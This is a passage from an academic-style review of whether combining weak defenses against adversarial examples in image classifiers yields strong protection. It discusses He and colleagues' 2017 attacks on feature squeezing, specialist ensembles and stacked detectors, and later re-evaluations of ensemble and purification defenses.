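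He and colleagues attacked defended classifiers by building the defense into the loss and running the same kind of search. They then compared the mean distortions. The attack took up to three minutes per image and succeeded on at least 99% of the images in every experiment. A lower success rate could have made the comparison misleading, because an average over the successes leaves out the hard cases.

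### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the idea that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives an attacker more ways to construct adversarial examples. They remove some of this detail by reducing color depth and by applying a median filter. Reducing the color depth to *b* bits rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 2<sup>*b*</sup> evenly spaced levels. At 1 bit, every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes black or white, depending on whether it was below or above 0.5, so a change of a few hundredths usually disappears. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window of pixels, which removes a lone bright pixel on a dark background.

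The detector measures the distance between the classifier's probabilities for two versions of an image by adding up the absolute differences. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the classifier assigns all the probability to a different label for each version. In the version of the detector that He and colleagues attacked, it rejects an image if the largest of the three pairwise distances exceeds 0.3076.

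This worked well against static attackers. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reported a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks then available. In their longer paper, Xu and colleagues tried up to eleven attacks on each test set, with thresholds chosen to reject no more than about 5% of harmless images. On MNIST, the best single filter caught 90.3% of successful attacks and the best combination caught 98.2%. The two filters compensated for each other's weaknesses on MNIST. Rounding to 1 bit caught only about 56% of a type of attack that changes a few pixels drastically, while the median filter caught 82% or more of it.

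On CIFAR-10, combining the filters raised the rate by less than one percentage point, from 83.6% to 84.5%, because the median filter alone already caught nearly everything the others did. On ImageNet, the gain was about four points, so the benefit of combining varied widely between datasets even before anyone attacked the combined defense.

Rounding pixel values hinders an adaptive attacker. A tiny change to a pixel hardly ever alters its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and gives the search no direction. Warren He and colleagues therefore ran the search on the classifier without the rounding. They tested each intermediate image on the classifier with the rounding, kept the least distorted one that fooled it, and restarted several times from randomly perturbed copies of the original. The median filter needed no such workaround, so they included it in the network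 under attack.

To attack the full detector, they ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both equally. The third branch, which classified a rounded version of the image, supplied no gradients, but they still computed its output and kept only images whose overall score was below the threshold.

| Defense under attack | MNIST, mean distortion | CIFAR-10, mean distortion |
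|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Color depth alone | 3.86 (1 bit) | 0.945 (3 bits) |
| Median filter alone | 1.29 (3×3), 1.57 (2×2) | 0.205 (2×2) |
| Full detector | 4.76 (1 bit and 2×2) | 0.601 (3 bits and 2×2) |

The median filter alone gives almost no protection against this attacker, and some versions make the attack easier. With a 5×5 window on MNIST, the attack needs a distortion of only 0.612, less than half of what it needs against the undefended classifier, perhaps because such a wide window erases much of the pen stroke. Rounding to 1 bit nearly triples the required distortion on MNIST, but with 2 bits it is only 1.69, and with 3 or more bits, rounding makes hardly any difference.

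On MNIST, evading the full detector requires 23.3% more distortion than evading its strongest layer. The linear-layer illustration gives 41% for two equally strong layers at right angles. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had a mean detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for ordinary photographs, so the detector rated them as less suspicious on average.

### How a combination can look weaker than one of its layers

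On CIFAR-10, beating the full detector required a distortion of 0.601, 36% less than beating its color-depth layer alone. Oddly, adding a filter and a comparison seems to have made the detector easier to beat.

Each figure in the table is the smallest distortion that one particular attack found, so it is an upper bound on the smallest that exists. The mean of 0.945 against rounding shows that an average distortion of 0.945 is enough, but 0.7 or 0.5 might also have been enough. The attack on rounding alone was also rather crude, because its search used no information about the rounding and succeeded only when it happened to find images that survived it. In the attack on the full detector, the smoothed branch pushed the search toward images that keep their wrong label when the pixels are altered somewhat. Such images may well survive rounding too. If so, the attack on the combination was simply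 a better attack on rounding than the one designed for rounding alone.

An appendix to the preprint shows how much such figures depend on the attack method. He and colleagues also attacked 1-bit rounding by searching directly among images that were already black and white. This attack again succeeded every time, but its mean distortion was 7.49 instead of 3.86. Part of the increase was unavoidable, because rounding the original digits moves them by 2.57. If the team had tried only this method, the full detector, at 4.76, would have looked 36% weaker than its strongest layer on MNIST as well.

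In their conference slides, He and colleagues point to the decision rule as another possible reason. An attacker can succeed without completely fooling the strongest layer. Suppose the classifier gives an altered image a 55% probability of the wrong label and 45% of the right one, and gives the rounded version of that image the reverse. The classifier labels the rounded version correctly, but the distance between the two lists of probabilities is only 0.2, so the detector accepts the image and the system returns the wrong label. At a threshold of 0.3076, no single probability can differ between the two lists by more than about 0.15, which limits this loophole to images on which the classifier is nearly undecided. An attack that stops as soon as the wrong label becomes the most probable will produce a fair number of such images.

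One could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the images that beat the full detector also fool the classifier after rounding. He and colleagues do not report this check. Until someone does it, the 36% is best read as a sign of how rough the comparison is. The same roughness affects the 23% on MNIST. The combination's advantage looks too small if the attack on the single layer is poor, and too large if the attack on the combination is poor.

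### The designers' reply, and a stronger standard attack

Xu and colleagues, who designed feature squeezing, did not accept the attack as conclusive. In the final version of their paper, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2018, they ran the Berkeley code against their own MNIST detector. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, compared with the 100% that He and colleagues had reported. It succeeded on 44% when the target was the next digit up and on 24% when the target was the classifier's least likely label. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to a different classifier and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. They could use such a strict threshold on MNIST because the two filters hardly change an ordinary digit, and the detector still rejected only about 4% of harmless images.

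They also objected to how success was measured. The attack could change any pixel by any amount, and many of the resulting digits looked unrecognizable or obviously suspicious. When they clipped every pixel's change to 0.3, a limit that many papers use for MNIST, the attack's success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

This argument has some merit. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the cutoff at 0.5. Under that limit, the attacker can alter the rounded image only at the gray edges of the strokes. But the paper describes the test as clipping the alterations, and clipping an alteration that relied on large changes is a much weaker attack than searching from the start for one within the limit. The 1% rate therefore shows that the old attack rarely works after clipping, but not how well an attack designed for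 the limit would work. The argument also applies only to black-and-white digits. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on color images, because they had no version of one of their filters that would work with it.

They next made the defense unpredictable by drawing the cutoff for black and white at random around 0.5. The attacker's three success rates dropped from 68%, 44% and 24% to about 17%, 16% and 8%. They then attacked again, optimizing against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once, and the rates rose to about 47%, 35% and 29%, though the alterations were larger and more conspicuous. Randomness helped, but this fairly obvious change to the attack recovered more than half of the drop in success rates.

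Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran standard attacks against the same combined detectors, with the same thresholds, but raised κ instead of tailoring the attacks to the defense. At the κ of 10 that Xu and colleagues had used, Carlini and Wagner's attack evaded the CIFAR-10 detector on 32% of images, counting any wrong label as a success. The rate rose to 96% at a κ of 50 and 100% at 70. On MNIST, it rose from 0% at a κ of 10 to 87% at 40, and a related attack that favors changing fewer pixels reached 97%.

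The detector flags an image when the classifier's outputs on the image and its squeezed copies differ by more than a threshold, but a wrong answer with a large margin tends to survive squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the filters also disturb ordinary photographs so much that the threshold has to be 1.14, on a scale that ends at 2, to keep false alarms near 5%. If the classifier gives the wrong label 80% on the unsqueezed image and the right label 75% on a squeezed copy, the distance is 1.1 and the image passes.

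Attacks with higher confidence distort the image more. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 0.27 at a κ of 10 to 1.42 at 50, or about 6.5/255 per value, which Sharma and Chen still consider a minimal visual change. Their MNIST attacks made very large changes to individual pixels, so those attacks did not resolve the objection about the limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen did show that the high detection rates had depended on how the static attacks were set. By the definition used here, a weak defense at least stops static attackers, and feature squeezing did so only when they did not aim for high confidence.

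### Specialists and a generalist

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) took another approach, combining classifiers trained on different subsets of the image categories. They had noticed that adversarial examples made from one category tend to be misclassified into a small set of others. An altered picture of an automobile, for instance, is usually classified as a truck, a ship or a frog. They reasoned that the classifiers would disagree about such an image, and that the system could use this disagreement to reject it.

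For ten categories, the defense uses one generalist classifier and 20 specialists. For each category, one specialist learns to distinguish the categories that account for the top 80% of its confusions, and another learns to distinguish the rest. An attacker who wants the answer "truck" must consider 11 classifiers, because exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs covers "truck" and the generalist covers every category. Unless all 11 agree, the system averages the outputs of all 21, which lowers the confidence, and it rejects inputs with low confidence.

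He and colleagues attacked this by adding up the penalties of the classifiers that can name the target:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{j:\,y^*\in U_j}J(F_j(x'),y^*).$$

Here *y*\* is the target label and *U<sub>j</sub>* is the set of labels that classifier *F<sub>j</sub>* can give. The sum combines the 11 classifiers into one function with one gradient. The researchers picked the targets at random and kept only images that the ensemble misclassified with a confidence above 0.9997. This was its average confidence on unaltered digits, so no reasonable confidence threshold would reject the images. The experiment covered only MNIST because the classifiers that Abbasi and Gagné had described for CIFAR-10 were inaccurate even on ordinary images.

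The mean distortion needed to fool the ensemble was 3.87. A single generalist classifier required 3.65 when the attack had to match that classifier's average confidence on harmless digits, so adding twenty classifiers increased the required distortion by only 6%. In the 33 cases where the target was one of the usual confusions, which the specialists were supposed to guard against, the mean was only 3.06.

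The preprint reported a distortion of 2.50 for the ensemble, 81.2% more than for an undefended classifier. That percentage follows from using the 1.38 from the feature-squeezing experiments as the baseline, but the attack in those experiments could settle for whichever wrong label was nearest, while the attack on the ensemble had to produce a particular one. For the published version, He and colleagues required both attacks to produce a specific wrong label with high confidence. Both distortions rose, but the ensemble's advantage shrank from 81% to 6%, so most of the apparent benefit of combining defenses had come from giving the ensemble's attacker a harder task.

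### Three unrelated detectors

The parts of feature squeezing and specialists+1 were designed to work together. To test a combination that wasn't designed this way, He and colleagues put three unrelated detectors under the any-detector rule. Gong and colleagues had trained a second network to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues had trained a similar network that reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Feinman and colleagues had instead estimated how densely ordinary images cluster around a new image in the classifier's last hidden layer, and flagged images in sparse regions.

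The attack has to find an image that the classifier *F* gets wrong and that all three detectors pass. He and colleagues reduced this to an ordinary attack on a single classifier *G*, using a construction from Carlini and Wagner. It works as follows:

1. Take *D*(*x*), the highest of the three detector scores, which is positive if any detector fires.
2. Keep the classifier's ten logits as the first ten scores of *G*.
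3. Add an eleventh category, "adversarial", with the score (*D*(*x*) + 1) × max<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*x*)<sub>*i*</sub>, that is, the largest ordinary logit multiplied by one more than the detector score.
4. Attack *G*, and accept any wrong label except the eleventh.

Suppose the largest logit is 12 and the detectors score −0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. Then *D* is 0.1, the eleventh category scores 13.2, and *G* classifies the image as adversarial. If the attacker lowers the third detector's score to −0.1, the eleventh category scores 10.8 and the ordinary label wins with 12. So, as long as the largest logit is positive, *G* gives an ordinary label only when every detector has passed the image. Because *D* is the highest detector score, the search always works on the detector that currently has that score.

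The form of the product in step 3 matters. Carlini and Wagner explain that if the penalty varies over several orders of magnitude, no value of *c* balances it properly against the distortion and the search fails, so they built *G* to be mostly linear. They warn that a defense often appears much more robust than it is when the attack uses the most obvious loss function.

The attack on *G* succeeded on every image. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%. A distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

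In their list of contributions, He and colleagues write that beating the ensemble takes only slightly more distortion than beating its strongest detector. The paper gives no distortions for the individual detectors, though, and the available evidence suggests otherwise. Carlini and Wagner found that Gong's detector alone raised the distortion by less than 5% on CIFAR-10, and He and colleagues consider Metzen's about equally effective and Feinman's the weakest. If 5% is about right for the strongest detector, the combination required roughly 50% more distortion than that detector alone. That is a larger relative gain than feature squeezing showed, but over detectors that add almost nothing individually.

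### Does transfer explain the result?

Warren He and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples transferred between detectors, making the attacker's task easier. To test this, they made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tried them on the other two.

| Examples made against | Share that also fool Gong | Share that also fool Metzen | Share that also fool Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
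| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The rates put bounds on how often an attacker who knew of only one of the three detectors would have beaten the whole combination. Of the examples made against Metzen's detector, 51% also fool Gong's and 92% fool Feinman's, so at least 43% must fool all three. The same arithmetic gives at least 39% for examples made against Gong's detector. For examples made against Feinman's detector, the figure is at most 18%.

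Transfer only partly explains the main result. The high rates in the last column mostly reflect how little Feinman's detector stops. Between the two stronger detectors, about half of the examples fail to transfer, so each detector catches many attacks made for the other, and adding the second helps against an attacker who targets only one. The attack on *G* succeeded on every image, including those where a transferred attack would have failed, because it searched for a nearby image that satisfied all the conditions at once. It would have found one even at a transfer rate of zero, provided such an image existed.

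He and colleagues seem to have come to a similar view. In the preprint, they wrote that the table shows why the combination is not significantly more secure, but in the published version they call transfer one possible reason. A proper test would compare combinations whose parts have high and low transfer rates, and check whether those with high rates take less distortion to beat.

### What three combinations can establish

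A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one, because a stronger attack might succeed where an earlier one failed. These combinations have adversarial examples at the reported distortions, and better attacks can only lower those distortions. These results are enough to refute the idea that combining weak defenses reliably produces a strong one, whether or not the defenses were carefully chosen to work together.

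The paper by He and colleagues does not show that every combination fails, though its title might suggest so. Their preprint called combining weak defenses "insufficient for defending against an adaptive attacker", but the published version softens this, concluding that it "does not always perform better" and that future work may find a combination that performs better. Meng and colleagues (2020) claimed to have found one in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*.

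The choice of defenses also limits the conclusion. When Carlini and Wagner tried Gong's detector on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant false alarms on 40% of ordinary images, even though the attackers did not know about the detector. Its designers had never claimed that it worked on such images. The third experiment therefore combined a nearly useless detector with two others, which is less informative than combining defenses that each have some effect.

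The small size of the images probably matters less. He and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models are easier to fool, and their own attacks needed far less distortion on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If anything, the problem is that the specialists experiment used only MNIST. Carlini and Wagner caution against testing on MNIST alone, because several defenses that made a modest difference on its handwritten digits made none on CIFAR-10.

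These results assume an attacker with full access, who can search privately and submit only the finished image. An outsider has to submit failed attempts to the system itself, where its operator can see them. Xu and colleagues found that their detectors flagged 20% to 25% of the adversarial examples that did not fool the classifier, compared with 4% to 8% of harmless images. An operator who watches for repeated alarms might therefore notice the search long before it succeeds. The Berkeley experiments did not measure this protection.

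In their slides, He and colleagues list the changes as +23%, −36%, +6% and +60%, and answer the question of whether ensemble defenses are stronger with "Not these ones". But increases of 23% and 60% are not negligible, and the preprint's 81% would have been even harder to call small. If something outside the attacker's control capped the distortion at 0.15, the three detectors would have stopped the average attack, but the bare classifier would not have. The four figures also have different baselines, and only the two for feature squeezing compare a combination with its strongest part.

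The alterations that beat the three detectors on CIFAR-10 were too small for a person to see. A single robustly trained classifier does much better. The best one that Tramèr cites correctly classified 30% of CIFAR-10 images against alterations of up to 1.45. Those images alone put the average distortion an attacker needs above 0.43, more than twice the 0.18 that beat the detectors.

MNIST is harder to judge. He and colleagues call a distortion of 4.76 "very small", but it is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, which anyone would notice. Xu and colleagues looked at digits from the same kind of attack and found many of them suspicious. But one of the standard attacks in their own tests also had a mean distortion of 4.76, and they counted its successes without objecting to the distortion. That attack spread the change over many pixels, changing none by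 much more than 0.3. Whether 4.76 is small depends on how the change is distributed across the pixels, which the L2 norm doesn't measure.

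## Later ensemble defenses and their re-evaluation

In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues argued that the Berkeley team had combined too few defenses, and that an ensemble can block attacks if it is large and varied enough. They described the Berkeley team's 2017 combinations as having fewer than three weak defenses each. That is an undercount, since one had three detectors and another had 21 classifiers, but nobody in 2017 had tried anything like the 72 different defenses that Meng's team trained.

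Most later work reports accuracy under attack instead of mean distortion. The tester lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a fixed limit, often 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and counts the images that the classifier still gets right. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that, at 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got 0% of images right, while two single classifiers trained on adversarial examples got 45% and 47%. An ensemble of weak defenses has to beat both of those to justify running many networks.

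### Attacking the members instead of the vote

Meng's defense, Athena, consists of many classifiers that each transform the image in a different way. One rotates it by 90 degrees, another shifts it, and others blur it, compress it, add noise or reduce the number of colors. Each classifier then labels the result with a network trained on images transformed in the same way. The first version used 72 classifiers on MNIST. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) later added 22 classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

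The team tried five decision rules: picking one member at random, taking a majority vote, taking a vote that counts each member's two most likely labels, averaging the members' probabilities, and averaging their logits.

To show that larger and more varied ensembles do better, Meng and colleagues first used an "ideal" rule, which counts the ensemble as right whenever at least one member is right. Against the strongest version of DeepFool, a standard attack, accuracy under this rule rose from 57% to 95% as they added members. But no real system can follow this rule, because it would have to identify which member is right. On the same altered images, none of the five real rules got above 50%. They missed much of the benefit of variety because the members with the right answer were in the minority.

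Athena did very well against other static attacks. The strongest Carlini and Wagner attack in the MNIST tests cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 13%. The majority vote and the other rules recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but so did each of the 72 members on its own, the worst of which scored 93%. Since a single rotation or blur can undo this attack, the result is little evidence that combining 72 members helps.

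Attackers who could only query the system had mixed results. In the CIFAR-100 tests, Meng and colleagues trained a substitute model on the system's answers and attacked the substitute. At the larger distortions, about 60% of the resulting images also fooled a 12-member Athena, compared with 72% for the undefended classifier. A second attack, which submits up to 5,000 queries to search for the nearest misclassified image, did worse against Athena. Its images needed 1.4 to 16 times as much distortion as they did against the undefended classifier, and the gap widened with more queries. This result is the best evidence in Athena's favor, and it concerns the kind of attacker that a public service usually faces.

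The white-box attack matters most for the reply to the 2017 result. It works as follows:

1. Pick a member that the attack has not yet fooled.
2. Compute the gradient for that member alone, and take one step of fixed size in the direction that increases its error.
3. If the total distortion now exceeds the limit, discard the step and stop.
4. Otherwise, cross off every remaining member that the new image fools, and return to step 1 until enough members are crossed off.

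This procedure is a weak way to attack a vote. Each step targets one member and can undo the progress made against another. The procedure never rechecks a member it has crossed off, so it can stop while the vote still gives the right answer. It also never tries a smaller step when a full one exceeds the limit.

The limit applies to relative distortion, the L2 norm of the alteration divided by the L2 norm of the image. On MNIST, the limits ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. At 1.0, the attack cut the majority vote's accuracy from 99.44% to 6%, but that much distortion is enough to turn the whole image black, so any classifier would fail. A single step of the attack changes each pixel value by 0.1, which on a typical digit is a relative distortion of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, the attack therefore probably stopped before changing anything, and its images fooled fewer than one of the 72 members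 on average. At 0.4, which allows a step or two, they fooled about seven members, and the majority vote was still right more than 90% of the time.

The CIFAR-100 results are easier to interpret because the steps were much smaller. The attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of images at a limit of 0.05 and on 71.8% at 0.275. For a typical photograph, a relative distortion of 0.05 is enough to change every value by about 7/255. If 7.4% were close to the true failure rate at that limit, Athena would still classify more than 90% of the images it originally got right. Under nearly the same limit, the two adversarially trained classifiers that Sitawarin and colleagues tested kept less than 60% of their correct answers, on the easier CIFAR-10. By the same reasoning that Tramèr applied to detectors, such a large advantage for a collection of blurs and shifts is far more likely to reflect a poor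 attack than real robustness.

Meng's team gave two further arguments for the defense. The first was that attacking it is slow. The strongest images took 34 seconds each on CIFAR-100 and about ten minutes on MNIST, which is 170 and about 300 times as long as a static attack, but this would hardly deter anyone with a reason to attack. The second was that a detector caught 89.8% of the most distorted MNIST images. The attack made no attempt to evade the detector, however, so the test measures its performance only against a static attacker. The detector was Feinman's, which He and colleagues had judged the weakest of their three.

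The later version of the paper adds a better attack, which follows the average gradient of all the members that the attacker knows. The attack succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more members, and it didn't need more distortion to do so. But it also averaged over random rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts and noise, so it was partly optimized to survive rotations that Athena never makes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do better by sampling more transformations, which would take more computation. None of the re-evaluations discussed below included Athena, so the case for it rests on attacks that its own designers built. At most, those attacks support the claim that a varied ensemble slows down an attacker who can only submit queries.

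### Gradients that lead the attack astray

Another way to use many weak defenses is to draw a few at random for each image, so that the attacker does not know which ones will be used. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) built such a system for ImageNet in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. It applies a random selection of transformations to each image, in random order and with random settings. The hope is that an attacker's alteration that survives one selection will fail against the next. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. A summary by NVIDIA gives the accuracy under attack as 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five.

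Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so Raff's team trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used the networks' gradients in the attack. This is a recognized technique, and it made the test adaptive, but the test's strength depends on how accurate the imitations were.

Sitawarin and colleagues checked this on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the defense with help from its designers. They then ran the same 40-step attack with different sources of gradients.

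| Gradients used by the attack | Accuracy, all 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Learned imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| None (ignore the transformation) | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

The imitations were so poor that the attack did better by ignoring the transformations. This was partly because each output pixel in the imitation networks depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, while cropping an image 224 pixels wide can move its content much farther. The researchers had also trained the imitations on clean images, but during the attack the imitations received images that other transformations had already altered. Because the gradient passes through the whole chain, one bad imitation can spoil it. Combining many transformations therefore made the attack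 harder but also made the test less reliable, and the two effects are hard to tell apart because both lower the attack's success rate.

Sitawarin and his colleagues then tried to make this kind of defense as strong as possible. They collected 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and searched automatically for the settings that best withstood attack. The usual attack on random defenses, which averages the gradient over many random draws, reduced the tuned defense's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% on unaltered images to 70.8%. AutoAttack, a widely used suite of standard attacks, reduced it to 85.5%, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

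Three changes accounted for the difference. The attack averaged the logits over the random draws before computing the loss, which made the gradient estimates less noisy. It gave more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, since this part tends to be similar across draws. It also accumulated momentum from earlier steps, so that random fluctuations partly canceled out. Accuracy fell only to 23% with momentum but the old loss, and only to 51% with the other two changes but no momentum. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results leveled off, so the defense would have seemed fairly strong to a tester who ran a normal number of steps.

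Ensembles that don't use randomness can fail in the same way. Verma and Swami proposed an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each member answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. One member might learn to output 1 for cats, ships and frogs and 0 for everything else, while another learns a different split. Each category has its own string of ones and zeros, and the system chooses the category whose string is closest to the members' outputs. An attacker who flips only a few outputs should fail, just as a good code can recover a message despite a few errors. Attacks were also not supposed to transfer between members, because each member learns a different task.

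The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255, and nearly 40% when the limit was 0.5, half the full range. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recognized the second figure as a sign of a failed attack. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes.

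Tramèr's team traced the cause to the implementation. Each member's score went through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, a logarithm, the usual conversion to probabilities, and a second logarithm. These calculations lose numerical precision when a score is very high or very low, which makes the gradient useless. The team removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and replaced the loss with one based on logits, and accuracy dropped below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, restarted the search five times per label, and kept any successful attack found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%. The code-based rule for combining the members stayed the same throughout, and it seems to have contributed very little to the original 57% accuracy.

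In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of a single network, applied to noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues independently re-evaluated the defense and found that its randomness and its method of combining predictions obscured the gradients. When they used standard techniques for attacking randomized defenses, most of the claimed robustness disappeared.

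### Attacks that stop too early

The error-correcting ensemble was one of thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues chose from recent papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had run adaptive attacks of their own, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. The team still reduced the accuracy of every defense well below what its designers had claimed. All the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one group that did not reply.

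Another ensemble in the set came from Pang and colleagues, who trained its members to disagree about which wrong labels were most likely. They reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01. This time the gradients were fine, but the original attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so it could reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step went in the same direction.

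Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, but more steps made no further difference. These two changes to the original test caused most of the total drop. Three restarts per image lowered accuracy to 7%. Tramèr and his colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, and moves toward the original image along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This attack lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

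The third ensemble, EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. One uses full precision, the second uses 4 bits for its weights and 2 bits for the values passed between layers, and the third uses 2 bits for both. Coarse rounding should absorb small alterations, while the full-precision network keeps accuracy high on ordinary images. Sen and colleagues reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 40-step attack at a limit of 0.1.

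Tramèr's team averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran a 100-step attack on the average. They allowed alterations of up to 0.031, a much tighter limit than the designers' 0.1, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. Any alteration within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so the true accuracy at the designers' limit can be no higher than 1.5%.

EMPIR decides by vote, not by averaging its three networks' outputs, so an attacker needs only two networks to give the same wrong label, and an attack on the average may waste effort on the third. Tramèr and his colleagues knew this and planned to write a better loss if necessary, but the attack on the average was enough. An attack that doesn't match the decision rule can still be decisive when it succeeds, but when it fails, as Athena's often did, the failure is weak evidence that the defense works. Tramèr and his colleagues concluded that "ensembles of weak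 defenses still appear weak", though they did not attack EMPIR's three networks separately, so how much the vote improved on the best single network remains unknown.

### One bypass for a whole family

Each of these re-evaluations targeted a single defense. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether an attack on one defense also beats others that the attacker has never seen. It deals mainly with purifiers, which try to remove adversarial alterations from an image before the classifier receives it. Some purifiers are simple filters or compression schemes. The more powerful ones use diffusion, which adds noise to the image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, ideally along with the alteration.

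The attacker in this study had full access to one diffusion purifier but could not even query the targets. Wang and her colleagues altered the images using an ordinary step-by-step search, without techniques for improving transfer, and kept the changes within 4/255. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight other purifiers, five of them based on diffusion. The researchers counted only images that all the systems had classified correctly beforehand.

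Their explanation is that defenses trained or designed for the same goal become sensitive to the same alterations. If so, switching at random between purifiers gains little, because one altered image can defeat most of them. Keeping the choice of purifier secret would not help much either if a similar one is public.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret, though, because every purifier in the test passed its output to the same classifier, so the attacker had to cross only one boundary between right and wrong labels. An alteration strong enough to survive a diffusion purifier might also survive a simple blur, even if the two purifiers have little in common. Wang's team replies that the shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer, since attacks made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. This shows that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer,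 but the same pattern would appear if diffusion purifiers were simply harder to beat. Transfer among the five diffusion purifiers is better evidence for a shared weakness.

The result also depends on the attacker accepting any wrong label. When the attack had to produce one particular label within 4/255, transfer was close to zero for most methods. Wang and her colleagues tested transfer only between defenses of the same kind. They did not test whether an attack on a purifier also beats an adversarially trained classifier, and they left out detectors, which they do not expect to share weaknesses in this way.

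### Defenses that interfere with each other

A combination can also fall short because one defense damages another, even without an attacker. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing this automatically. The paper considers systems that face several different risks, so it combines defenses against adversarial examples, poisoned training data, leaks of private data, model theft and unfair treatment of groups.

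The first obstacle was getting the defenses to run. The framework included 11 of the 35 published techniques surveyed. To qualify, a technique's code had to work, reproduce its published result and produce output that the next stage could use, such as a cleaned dataset or a trained model, rather than only a score.

Landseer then runs the defenses in about 700 different combinations and compares how each defense performs in combination with how it performs alone. The results depended on the stage at which a defense operates (before, during or after training) and on the order of defenses within a stage. Order could matter, for instance, when a watermark consists of unusual training examples that let the owner recognize a stolen model. A tool that removes unusual examples could delete the watermark if it ran after the watermark was added, but not if it ran before.

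These tests do not answer the question He and colleagues asked, because most of the combined defenses target different attacks. But they are relevant to a common assumption behind stacking, that adding a layer never weakens a defense. The assumption holds for detectors if an input is rejected whenever any detector flags it and the list of attacks is fixed. It can fail for defenses that change the training data or the model, because each one then works with data or a model that its designers did not test.

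### Robust members and broken members

Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training to their tuned random-transformation defense and tested it alongside single networks. This is the closest available comparison for judging whether an ensemble of stronger parts would do better than the weak ensembles that failed.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, attacked at 16/255 |
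|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.1% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |
| Single adversarially trained network (Madry) | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| Single adversarially trained network (Zhang) | 81.3% | 46.9% | 87.4% | 33.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the random transformations alone kept accuracy at 29.9% under the best attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training added another 11 points, but the combination remained below both single networks, which had about the same accuracy on unaltered images. On Imagenette, adversarial training hardly helped. Sitawarin and his colleagues blame the attack they used to generate training examples. They ran it for only 50 steps because a longer attack would have taken too much computation, so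 the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

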